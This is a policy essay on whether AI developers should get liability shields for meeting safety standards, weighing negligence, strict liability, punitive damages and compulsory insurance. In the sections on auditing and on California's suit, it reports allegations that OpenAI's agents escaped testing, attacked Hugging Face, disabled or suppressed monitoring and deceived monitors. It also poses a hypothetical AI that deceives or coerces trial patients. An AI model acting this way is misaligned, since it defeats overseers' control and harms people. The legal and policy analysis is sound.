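A developer's own staff will sometimes find a danger that the people who wrote the standard never considered. Suppose that before the $10 billion cyberattack, the developer's engineers realise that monitoring accounts would cut the yearly chance of such an attack from 0.3% to 0.1%. Monitoring costs $2 million a year and prevents $20 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. Suppose also that victims would win 40% of the time if the developer had not monitored accounts, and 10% of the time if it had. Without a shield, the developer expects to pay $12 million a year in damages if it does not monitor, but only $3 million in total if it does ($2 million for the monitoring and $1 million in damages). With a complete safe harbor, it pays no damages either way, so monitoring only adds $2 million a year to its costs.

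Most proposals would withdraw the shield from a reckless developer, which gives a developer that knows about a serious danger some reason to act. But a developer cannot be reckless about a risk it never discovered. An internal memo describing a new danger might cause the developer to lose its protection, so the developer may prefer that nobody write it. Ordinary negligence law handles this better because failing to look for dangers can itself be negligent.

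*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in Japanese nuclear power. It cites research finding that governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'", so serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. This is good evidence that a company can follow procedures and still avoid bad news, but it adds little to the case against shields, because nuclear operators overlooked the problems even though Japanese law already made them strictly liable, with no upper limit.

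### Safer methods that earn no legal credit

Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that tort law discourages new safety methods even without a shield. Courts look to custom when they judge negligence, defective products and medical malpractice, so a firm that copies the conventional technology has a ready defense that a firm trying something new lacks. They conclude that reliance on custom "taxes innovators and subsidizes replicators of conventional technologies".

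A shield tied to a list of methods would make it more expensive for a developer to switch to a safer method. Suppose the standard requires a filter that screens a model's answers, and that the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster with the filter is 0.2%. A developer then invents a monitor that reads the model's internal activity, and replacing the filter with it would cut the chance to 0.1%. Expected harm would fall from $20 million to $10 million a year. The developer owes nothing after a disaster if it keeps the filter. Switching would forfeit the shield, and with a 30% chance of losing in court, the developer would expect to pay $3 million a year in damages. The monitor is therefore $3 million a year more expensive for the developer, even if the two systems cost the same to run. The developer could run both and keep the shield, but adding the monitor would bring no legal benefit.

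Parchomovsky and Stein probably overstate the problem for ordinary negligence cases outside medicine, where custom is only evidence and a court can find a whole industry careless, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. A supporter of a shield could also use their argument to defend it, because if juries distrust unfamiliar methods, a certifier with technical staff might recognise a better method sooner than a jury would and protect the developer that adopts it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already has some of this flexibility, because it lists security measures but lets a developer use others that achieve the same objective.

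Flexible wording would keep a standard from penalizing the developer with the new monitor, but it would not reward that developer for making its model safer than the standard requires. The extra precautions would be useful evidence of care in a negligence suit, but a fully shielded developer doesn't need such evidence.

### Influence over standards and certifiers

A shield makes a weak standard more valuable to developers. If a developer persuades the drafters to drop an expensive requirement, it saves money, but without a shield it may still have to pay for an accident that the requirement would have prevented. A shield removes that liability. It also weakens the developer's reason to hire an auditor who finds its mistakes, because a developer that remains liable may have to pay for the ones the auditor misses, while a shielded developer mainly wants the certificate.

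Developers already try to influence which standards count. In an August 2025 letter about AI regulation in California, OpenAI (2025) urged the state to ensure that companies "adhere to global and federal safety ecosystems". Illinois SB 3444, which OpenAI supported the following year, would have let developers qualify for a shield by agreeing to European safety requirements or to federal testing. A company that operates in many jurisdictions has a legitimate reason to want one set of rules, but it also benefits if those are rules it has already accepted.

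However, developers do not always want weaker rules. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had lobbied against California's SB 53, later called for the law to go further. One expert told the magazine that this could also hinder competitors and help OpenAI present itself as an advocate of safety after the Hugging Face incident. A large developer can gain from a demanding rule if it already complies and its smaller rivals do not. The more likely distortion is therefore a standard that matches what the leading developers already do, whether or not that is enough.

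This objection is partly a prediction, because nobody has yet seen how AI developers behave when meeting a standard gives them immunity from damages. But they would have much more money at stake than under SB 53, where a violation costs a developer at most $1 million. A full shield in the $10 billion case could save a developer up to 10,000 times as much.

### Lawsuits as a source of information

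*Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) argues that the tort system also produces socially valuable information about how to avoid accidents. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and other companies and the people who revise the safety standard can learn from what comes out. A shield that ends lawsuits early could therefore make the standard worse, because its drafters would learn less about how earlier precautions failed.

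How much information from lawsuits is lost depends on the type of shield. Full immunity can end a suit before the parties exchange any evidence. An affirmative defense lets victims examine whether the developer complied, but a judge may decide they do not need documents about dangers the standard does not mention, which are the dangers its drafters would most need to know about.

California's investigation of OpenAI suggests that developers may withhold a good deal of information. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). He also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information",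 along with blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI replies that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the incident, which included publishing detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The figure of 80 incidents came from a public investigation, so a shield against private lawsuits would not have kept it secret. Private suits are an unreliable source of information because most of them settle, and the parties often agree to keep the documents confidential. Mandatory incident reports, which California, New York and Illinois have adopted, can reach the authorities years before a trial. But the developer writes those reports, whereas a plaintiff's lawyer is paid to find what the developer left out.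 The two sources complement each other, so a legislature that gives up the information from lawsuits should strengthen its reporting requirements.

### Weil on the risk that remains

Gabriel Weil, a critic of SB 3444, had made a more fundamental objection two years earlier. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) examined an early version of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor later vetoed. That version would have held developers liable only if they failed to take precautions set out in the statute, such as protecting the model from theft, building in a way to shut it down and following a written safety plan. Weil supported these requirements but thought them insufficient because AI safety "remains unsolved as a technical problem", so even a developer that adopted every NIST standard and industry best practice could not be sure that its model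 was safe.

In that situation, the public bears the residual risk. Victims would also struggle to prove that a safety plan was inadequate if nobody had thought of a better one when the developer wrote it. Weil proposes strict liability because he wants developers to ask what would make their systems safe, "not just what boxes they have to check".

Suppose a model would cause $100 million of expected harm a year if its developer took no precautions. The precautions listed in the standard would prevent $60 million of it. Reasonable precautions not on the list would prevent another $20 million. Only methods not yet invented could prevent the last $20 million.

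| Rule | What a developer that follows the list does next | Expected harm it does not pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Full shield | Stops at the list | $40 million |
| Negligence, if courts work well | Adds the other reasonable precautions | $20 million |
| Strict liability, if it can pay | Adds them and looks for new methods | None |

Weil is thus arguing against ordinary negligence law as well as shields. A reader who finds strict liability too harsh can still object to a shield, because the shield leaves the public to bear harm that reasonable, already available precautions would have prevented.

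Strict liability also has problems. Weil responds to the concern that it would discourage innovation by arguing that building frontier systems should still be profitable if they create more value than harm. That holds only if developers can charge for most of the value they create, the assumption Schwartzstein and Shleifer dropped in their model of valuable activities. Also, no liability rule can make a developer pay more than it has. Weil recognises this and proposes compulsory insurance, along with punitive damages for smaller accidents, based on the size of the disaster that might have happened.

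His premise about the state of the technology has held up well since 2024. In the suit against OpenAI, Bonta cites the company's own research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it is also a strong reason not to base a shield on industry best practice, because a developer could follow that practice fully and still have the problem.

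### What an auditor can check in today's AI standards

A standard can justify a full shield only if compliance ensures that a developer's models are acceptably safe and outsiders can verify that compliance. Present AI standards are better at making compliance verifiable than at ensuring safety.

The safety and security chapter of the EU code, published in July 2025, is one of the most detailed standards. A developer that signs the code must write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. It must test its most capable models for four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Independent evaluators must test the models too, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from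 two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health. An auditor could check nearly all of these requirements.

The code does not set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Each developer defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable and justifies the decision to the AI Office. The other documents that a legislature might use leave the same decision to the developer:

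| Document | What an outsider can check | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Safety chapter of the EU code | Whether the developer tested for the named risks, used outside evaluators and reported incidents on time | How much risk is acceptable and which safeguards are sufficient |
| A developer's own framework | Whether its tests and safeguards match what it published | Which results count as dangerous and when to change the framework |
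| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Whether the developer has a process for finding, measuring and managing risks | Almost everything else |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a review of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes this as deliberate. Regulating AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Even basic questions, such as how detailed the frameworks should be, are still open. The review supports the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies, and says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. A full shield based on such a law would protect developers as though it were already known which precautions are enough, while the evidence is still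 being gathered.

Compliance with a developer's own framework can also be hard to establish. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI released the model without keeping the safety commitments that SB 53 had made legally binding (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputes this. Such a dispute could now lead to a civil penalty, but under a full shield it could determine whether the victims of a catastrophe receive any compensation.

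A safeguard can also exist and still fail. According to Bonta, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor with a checklist might have confirmed that the monitoring was in place without discovering that the agents could turn it off. Johnson also cites testimony to Congress from testing organisations, such as the nonprofit METR, that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A standard based on current practice might approve these methods.

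Kierans and colleagues consider developers' practices so opaque that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to verify their safety claims. They still suggest that a liability cap could persuade developers to accept federal certification. But they would first strengthen the NIST framework to require developers to document how they deal with new dangers and why they accept particular risks.

### California's suit against OpenAI

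California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's experimental agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint gives some idea of whether a serious case against a developer would depend on a written standard.

For the most part, it does not. Bonta mainly alleges that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment with too little supervision. He also alleges that the company removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint, lists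 among the allegedly unfair acts developing highly capable models without safeguards commensurate with the level of risk. That allegation rests on a general duty of care, and a court would have to decide what the duty required.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which are written standards that the company set for itself. Bonta uses this allegation mainly to support his charge that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Proving that it had followed every internal policy would help OpenAI against part of the deception case, but the state could still argue that the policies were inadequate for such capable models.

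A complete shield would remove that second argument even in a case where it applied. Suppose a certifier had approved OpenAI's safeguards for released models under a standard that did not cover containing models during tests. A rule that treated the certificate as a defense to every claim would excuse a containment failure, even though the certifier had never examined containment. The California Attorney General's press release *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, which is close to Weil's point about residual risk.

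But neither of the main shield proposals would have blocked this suit. SB 3444 covers only catastrophic harm, and Dean Ball's plan covers only misuse by other people. Xinhua reports that Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, restitution and any profits from the violations. He is also not asking for damages on behalf of Hugging Face. A shield would be more relevant to a case like Florida's suit over harms linked to ChatGPT, because that suit includes claims for negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

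### Replies from supporters of a shield

Supporters can accept much of this criticism and answer that it applies only to bad standards. A fixed list of requirements is predictable but goes out of date, so a standard could instead require the state of the art, as the EU code already does for model evaluations. The developer with the better monitor would then keep its protection, and competitors would eventually have to catch up. But after a disaster, somebody would have to decide what the state of the art had been on the day of the attack. Juries answer nearly the same question in negligence cases, so the shield would lose much of its predictability, which was the main reason to have it.

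A standard based on measured outcomes might avoid this dilemma by specifying a level of safety and letting developers choose how to reach it. This works for frequent accidents but is much harder for catastrophes, because a developer cannot demonstrate a very low risk from a clean record. If a type of model has caused no disaster in n years of operation, that record rules out only a yearly risk above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 disaster-free years, for example 100 similar models running for 30 years each. A certifier would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how often expert attackers get past the safeguards. Those measures are useful, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive monitors about their misbehavior, and a model that does so could also make its test results look better than they should.

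Frequent revision would help with dangers discovered between versions of a standard. The law firm O'Melveny notes that SB 53 directs state agencies to develop procedures for keeping its requirements current. A legislature could go further and make a shield expire unless an expert body renewed the standard at set intervals, for example every six months. Developers would still have little reason to act on a new danger before the next revision, unless the shield required them to report it immediately and deal with it before then.

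Ball, who has since moved to OpenAI according to Ziosi and colleagues, would discourage lenient certifiers by letting a public commission revoke their licenses. This should work well against a certifier that ignores obvious violations, but one that underestimates the risk of catastrophe is harder to catch. If its clients together have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, there is about a 90% chance that none will occur in ten years, and the certifier will look competent until one does. The commission would have to find the weakness through its own audits.

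Developers also have reasons other than damages to do more than a standard requires. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Public embarrassment and pressure from officials could explain this without any threat of a private lawsuit. Developers also face legal action from many kinds of plaintiffs. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) discusses complaints against the company by eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over autonomous cyberattacks and similar incidents. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders rather than damages, so a shield limited to damages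 might not affect it.

This is a good reply to the claim that a shielded developer would have no reason at all to exceed the standard. But reputation and public enforcement have mostly worked after somebody noticed an incident, which would be too late for a catastrophe. In this case, the victim noticed before the developer did.

A badly drafted shield could also weaken public enforcers. Under California law, conduct that a statute expressly authorises cannot be a public nuisance, and courts will not treat it as unfair competition if the legislature has specifically permitted it. A law that only limited damages would probably leave Bonta's claims intact, but one that declared compliant development lawful might give a developer a defence to both nuisance and unfair competition claims. A legislature that wants regulators to replace private lawsuits should therefore preserve the regulators' powers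 explicitly.

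## How catastrophic harm changes the argument

Most of the arguments so far apply to a $10 million accident as well as to a $10 billion one. But the largest harms weaken the threat of a lawsuit even without a shield, because a court cannot make a developer pay money it doesn't have. Some people infer that a shield against catastrophic liability gives up very little, while others think it would weaken that threat further.

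### Losses too large to pay, insure or compensate

Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. A company might easily pay for a $1 billion accident but not for a pandemic. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use an AI system to spread an even more destructive virus. No company could pay damages on that scale, so most of the loss would fall on the victims or the government.

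Insurance deals with this problem for many smaller risks. Insurers can cover a risk cheaply when many customers face it, when their losses don't all happen together, and when there are enough past claims to estimate how often losses occur. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions. It has only a handful of developers, a flaw in one popular model could harm thousands of businesses on the same day, and there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate the risk.

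Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that no company has more than about $20 billion of property and liability coverage. About $1.1 trillion of capital backs all such insurance in the United States. Ordinary policies also exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

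Insurers can sometimes price a danger with little data, as long as they have thought of it. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost them about $3 billion, yet Trout reports that US cyber insurers paid out only about a third of their premiums that year. They did much worse with dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long pandemic lockdowns. People who write safety standards have a similar problem. Many rules in older industries were written in response to particular accidents, but nobody can yet check an AI standard against a catastrophe it should have prevented.

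Some harms would also leave nobody to sue, or no working court to hear the case. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. If he is right, ordinary damages would not cover most of the risk, whether or not standards compliance limits liability.

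### How much a developer must have to lose

In the six-developer example, moving from the required care level 1 to level 2 costs the high-hazard developer an extra $20 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.8% to 0.2%. If its assets are A, up to $10 billion, the move lowers its expected damages by 0.6% of A. It therefore moves only if

0.006 × A > $20 million

which means that A must exceed about $3.33 billion. The table assumes that the standard is in force and that victims always win. Costs are in millions of dollars.

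| High-hazard developer's assets | Its own cost at level 1 | Its own cost at level 2 | Its choice if liable | Cost of a shield to society | Share of losses victims recover if it is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 18 | 32 | Level 1 | 0 | 10% |
| $3 billion | 34 | 36 | Level 1 | 0 | 30% |
| $4 billion | 42 | 38 | Level 2 | 40 | 40% |
| $10 billion or more | 90 | 50 | Level 2 | 40 | 100% |

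If the developer has less than $3.33 billion, a shield doesn't reduce deterrence, because the developer would do only the minimum anyway. If it has more, the shield costs society $40 million, even if the developer could pay only part of the damages. For example, a developer with $4 billion could cover only 40% of the victims' losses, but without the shield it would still take the right amount of care.

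The leading developers have much more than $3.33 billion. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's share-offering prospectus, the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, nearly forty times the threshold. Trout (2025) found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI's position is harder to judge. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a funding round that would exceed the threshold three times over. But the $1.25 trillion valuation mostly reflects expected future profits, and it could collapse after a catastrophe, just when victims needed the money. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). In December,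 *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected.

Victims might not get everything a developer owns, either. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so its suppliers could compete with victims for the same money if it failed. A rich parent company might put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Some smaller developers are probably below the threshold already. Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere, whose yearly revenues in 2025 were around $30 million and $100 million.

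### Whether a shield gives away anything valuable

A supporter of a shield can argue that liability for the largest harms is already too weak to be worth keeping. Weil, who opposes shields, provides part of this argument in an essay for Noema, where he imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company, so it would have no financial reason to care whether the harm might be even greater. This justifies a shield only if the remaining liability also doesn't make developers more careful. That would be true if developers had too little to lose, if victims had too little chance of winning, or if managers ignored such remote risks, as Ball suspects they do.

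Trout has a similar suspicion, though it is an untested intuition about two executives. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He thinks the race for market share distorts their decisions more than limited assets do.

Critics of a shield start from the same weakness but see it as a subsidy, because the public already bears the harm that a developer cannot pay for. In the example, a high-hazard developer with $4 billion chooses level 2, where the expected harm is $20 million. The developer expects to pay $8 million of that, and the public bears the other $12 million. With a shield, the developer stays at level 1 and pays nothing, so the public bears the full expected harm of $80 million. This argument assumes that the developer responds to the liability it still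 has and that no regulator already requires level 2.

For rich developers, the critics seem to be right. Weil's point applies to the part of a judgment that exceeds a company's assets, but the part below can still deter. Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, the probabilities stay the same, and the developer has $131 billion. The developer could pay only about 13% of the victims' losses, but moving to level 2 would still cut its expected damages by $786 million for an extra $20 million. With a shield, it would save the $20 million by not moving to level 2, which would add $6 billion to society's expected harm. The shield therefore adds far more expected harm than in the $10 billion case, even though the developer can pay a much smaller share of the loss.

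A developer's limited assets matter more when a precaution is expensive. A further measure might cost $500 million and cut the chance of the $1 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would reduce society's expected harm by $1 billion but the developer's expected damages by only $131 million, so the developer wouldn't pay for it. Liability alone would be enough only if the developer had more than $500 billion to lose. This is a good reason to combine liability with a demanding standard for catastrophic risks.

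The supporter's better reply is that victims may be unable to prove their case. In the $10 billion example, the high-hazard developer, however rich, stops at level 1 if victims would win less than a third of the time. Victims could easily win that rarely when an attacker has vanished and the company holds the evidence. But a legislature can make claims easier to prove, for example by making developers strictly liable, whereas a shield would block claims even when victims had the proof.

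### Compensation when liability does not deter

A liability shield can hurt victims even if it doesn't change how much care developers take. Suppose each of the six developers has only $2 billion and does the minimum with or without a shield. If one of them causes a $10 billion disaster, victims could recover a fifth of their losses without the shield, but nothing with it.

Governments would probably help some of these victims. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that no government can credibly promise to withhold relief after a major disaster. Taxpayers would then pay for a risk the developer had profited from. A legislature could avoid this by combining a liability shield with a compensation fund that developers pay into in advance. However, Trout points out that the main US fund for oil spills gets most of its income from a fixed tax per barrel, so careful and careless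 companies pay the same rate. Such a fund would compensate victims, but preventing the harm would also require strict regulation.

Compensating foreign victims would also be difficult. An AI catastrophe might cross many borders, and Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that countries differ widely in their compensation standards and in the capacity of their courts. An American fund might therefore exclude many of the people harmed by an American model.

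### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to charge developers for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and those who fall ill sue. The developer presumably believed the system was safe, and a system with similar flaws but longer-term goals might have done much worse. If training and releasing the trial system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would make the developer pay a millionth of the monetary value assigned to that loss.

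That could be a huge sum. At $10 million a life, which is close to the figures that US agencies use to evaluate safety rules, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80 quadrillion. A millionth of that is $80 billion. Weil would divide the total among the people who sue, so that each plaintiff receives

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

Here N is the expected harm that no court could compensate, $80 billion in this example. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and C_T is the total harm that courts could compensate. E_P measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable harms. If E_P equaled E_A, a patient with $2 million of the $100 million in ordinary damages would receive 2% of the $80 billion,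 or $1.6 billion. If E_P were half of E_A, the patient would receive $800 million.

Weil includes the last ratio because, as he concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, liability could lead companies to eliminate warning signs without doing much about the underlying danger. He gives E_P heavy weight so that the largest awards go to the injuries most closely connected to the catastrophic risk. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he also concedes that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce any warning.

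Trout objects that the awards would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout also argues that small harms that reliably indicate catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and that courts would estimate the connection inconsistently. This would confuse developers so much that they might spend the money on lawyers instead of safety. The constitutional problem looks serious because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be acceptable, and the patient's award would be 800 times the ordinary damages.

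The Hugging Face attack shows how uncertain the estimates would be. If a jury put the chance of the same failures causing a $16 trillion catastrophe at one in 10,000, the punitive damages would be $1.6 billion, but at one in a million they would be $16 million. Honest experts could defend either probability. A very large award would also bring back the original problem, since many developers could not pay $80 billion.

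Whether a shield would allow Weil's proposal depends on which smaller claims it covers. Illinois SB 3444 would have allowed the proposal because the bill protected developers only from liability for the largest harms. Ball's safe harbor would block it in misuse cases of every size. A simple bar on punitive damages, which takes little from victims in most cases, would block it entirely.

### Compulsory insurance

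Compulsory insurance adds an insurer's money to the developer's own. Suppose the high-hazard developer in the example has no assets but must carry $2 billion of coverage, at a premium equal to its expected claims. Moving to level 2 lowers the premium from $16 million to $4 million. That $12 million saving is less than the $20 million cost of the move, so the developer stays at level 1. With $4 billion of coverage, it would save $24 million and choose level 2. This works only if the insurer can tell how careful the developer is.

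In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) prefers insurers to the private certifiers in Ball's plan, because a certifier that developers choose and pay has a reason to be lenient, while an insurer loses money on its mistakes. Supporters of private certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products, but Weil points out that fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. His plan would give developers no immunity.

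Weil accepts that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks, because the insurer couldn't pay for those harms either. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the extreme risks. He also expects many precautions to reduce both insurable and extreme risks. Stronger containment during tests, for example, could prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face as well as something much worse.

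Trout thinks a law requiring perhaps $100 million of insurance for AI harms in general would achieve little. If the law allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. He would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion each for specific catastrophes, and he would ban such subsidiaries.

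Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of coverage might be available at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, but that the market would probably fail for coverage much above $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a jointly owned insurer. If developers refused, governments would make existing insurers cover them jointly.

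Even then, insurers may be unable to price each developer's risk accurately. Trout discusses work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt AI insurers can do this because cyber insurers have struggled to. If premiums depend only on the size of a developer's business, insurance could slow the developer's growth but would not reward it for being safer. In the worst case, a fixed-premium policy that paid the whole $10 billion would remove as much deterrence as a shield, although victims would at least receive the money. Trout replies that insurers can also refuse coverage unless a developer takes specific precautions. Those conditions would be another safety standard, which the insurer would have to keep improving.

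Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a different objection, which is that strict liability can make people pay twice for compensation. Many accident victims already have health or other insurance, and if developers must buy coverage for the same injuries, they pass on the cost in their prices. This would be a strong objection to strict liability for every minor AI accident, but it is weaker for catastrophes because many existing policies exclude them and strict liability for only the largest harms would duplicate much less coverage.

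### The Price-Anderson Act and Trout's proposal

The US nuclear industry combines compulsory insurance with a limit on liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor operators must pay for all the nuclear damages that courts award to the public, up to the limit, and must give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the following figures for one accident:

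| Source of money | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Payments of up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| Possible 5% surcharge on those payments | About $0.75 billion |
| **Total, which is also the industry's limit** | **About $16.3 billion** |

The private insurance for a site with one reactor costs about $1.1 million a year on average, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The other payments are due only after an accident whose damages exceed that insurance. They cannot exceed $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims might wait almost seven years for the full amount. If damages exceeded the liability limit, Congress would decide whether to pay more, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

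The cap applies whether or not an operator followed the safety rules. The act also covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage. A similar AI law could help victims of the $10 billion cyberattack, because the attacker's crime would not excuse the developer.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed a law that would give frontier developers strict, limited and exclusive liability for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Trout restated the idea in December 2025. The limit would keep insurance affordable. Exclusive liability would mean victims could sue only the developer, not the businesses that use its model, so insurers would not have to set aside money for several defendants in the same disaster.

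Trout answers the concern that a cap would invite carelessness by arguing that a company's assets already limit what it can pay. If the law sets the cap well above those assets and requires insurance, victims can collect more than they could before. This argument is convincing for a small developer, but a $16 billion cap would greatly reduce the liability of a developer with $131 billion in assets.

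Trout also argues that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. Whether that is true depends on which precautions are available. In the $1 trillion example, a developer that could pay in full would buy the $500 million measure if it were fully liable, but not if the law capped its liability at $200 billion. The ARCH Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises, has no cap, but without an insurance requirement, damages beyond the developers' assets would still go unpaid.

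Price-Anderson's record is encouraging, but the scheme has barely been tested. Its largest payout was about $71 million, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and no accident has used more than the first layer of insurance. The Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the Act would cap liability for a similar American accident at $47.8 billion. Critics call the gap between possible damage and the cap a subsidy for nuclear power. Supporters answer that victims get a reliable source of money, perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

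The nuclear scheme would also be harder to run with so few AI developers. To raise $15 billion, each of six developers would have to promise $2.5 billion, compared with $158 million per reactor. Anthropic could afford that, but a start-up probably couldn't. Oxford Law Blogs describes a proposal to make all frontier companies jointly pay for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot cover. This would give each company a reason to watch its rivals, but it would also make careful companies pay for damage that others cause.

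If private money runs out, the government could act as insurer of last resort, but it would have to charge for the risk to avoid another subsidy. Trout objects that the fees for government protection under Price-Anderson depended on a reactor's power output, so operators could not lower them by running the reactor more safely. For AI, he proposes that developers pay a fee before each large training run, based on the expected cost of a disaster. For a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million. The fee could affect a developer's decisions even if the disaster would destroy both the company and the courts, but it would not compensate anyone afterwards.

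The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. The survey's scoring would reward answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted, which in theory encourages honesty. Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee. He admits that the survey method needs more testing. Tran raises a more basic objection to government insurance for AI, which is that spending public money on private risks is harder to justify when the public benefit is less clear than it is for vaccines or renewable energy.

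## Evidence from industries where compliance limits liability

Economic models can't establish how strongly firms respond to liability, or how many would adopt a safety standard in exchange for reduced liability. American courts and legislatures have reduced liability in several industries, but researchers have studied only a few of these changes closely. The best data come from the small-aircraft industry, where protection from liability did not depend on meeting a standard.

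| Legal change | What earned the protection | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
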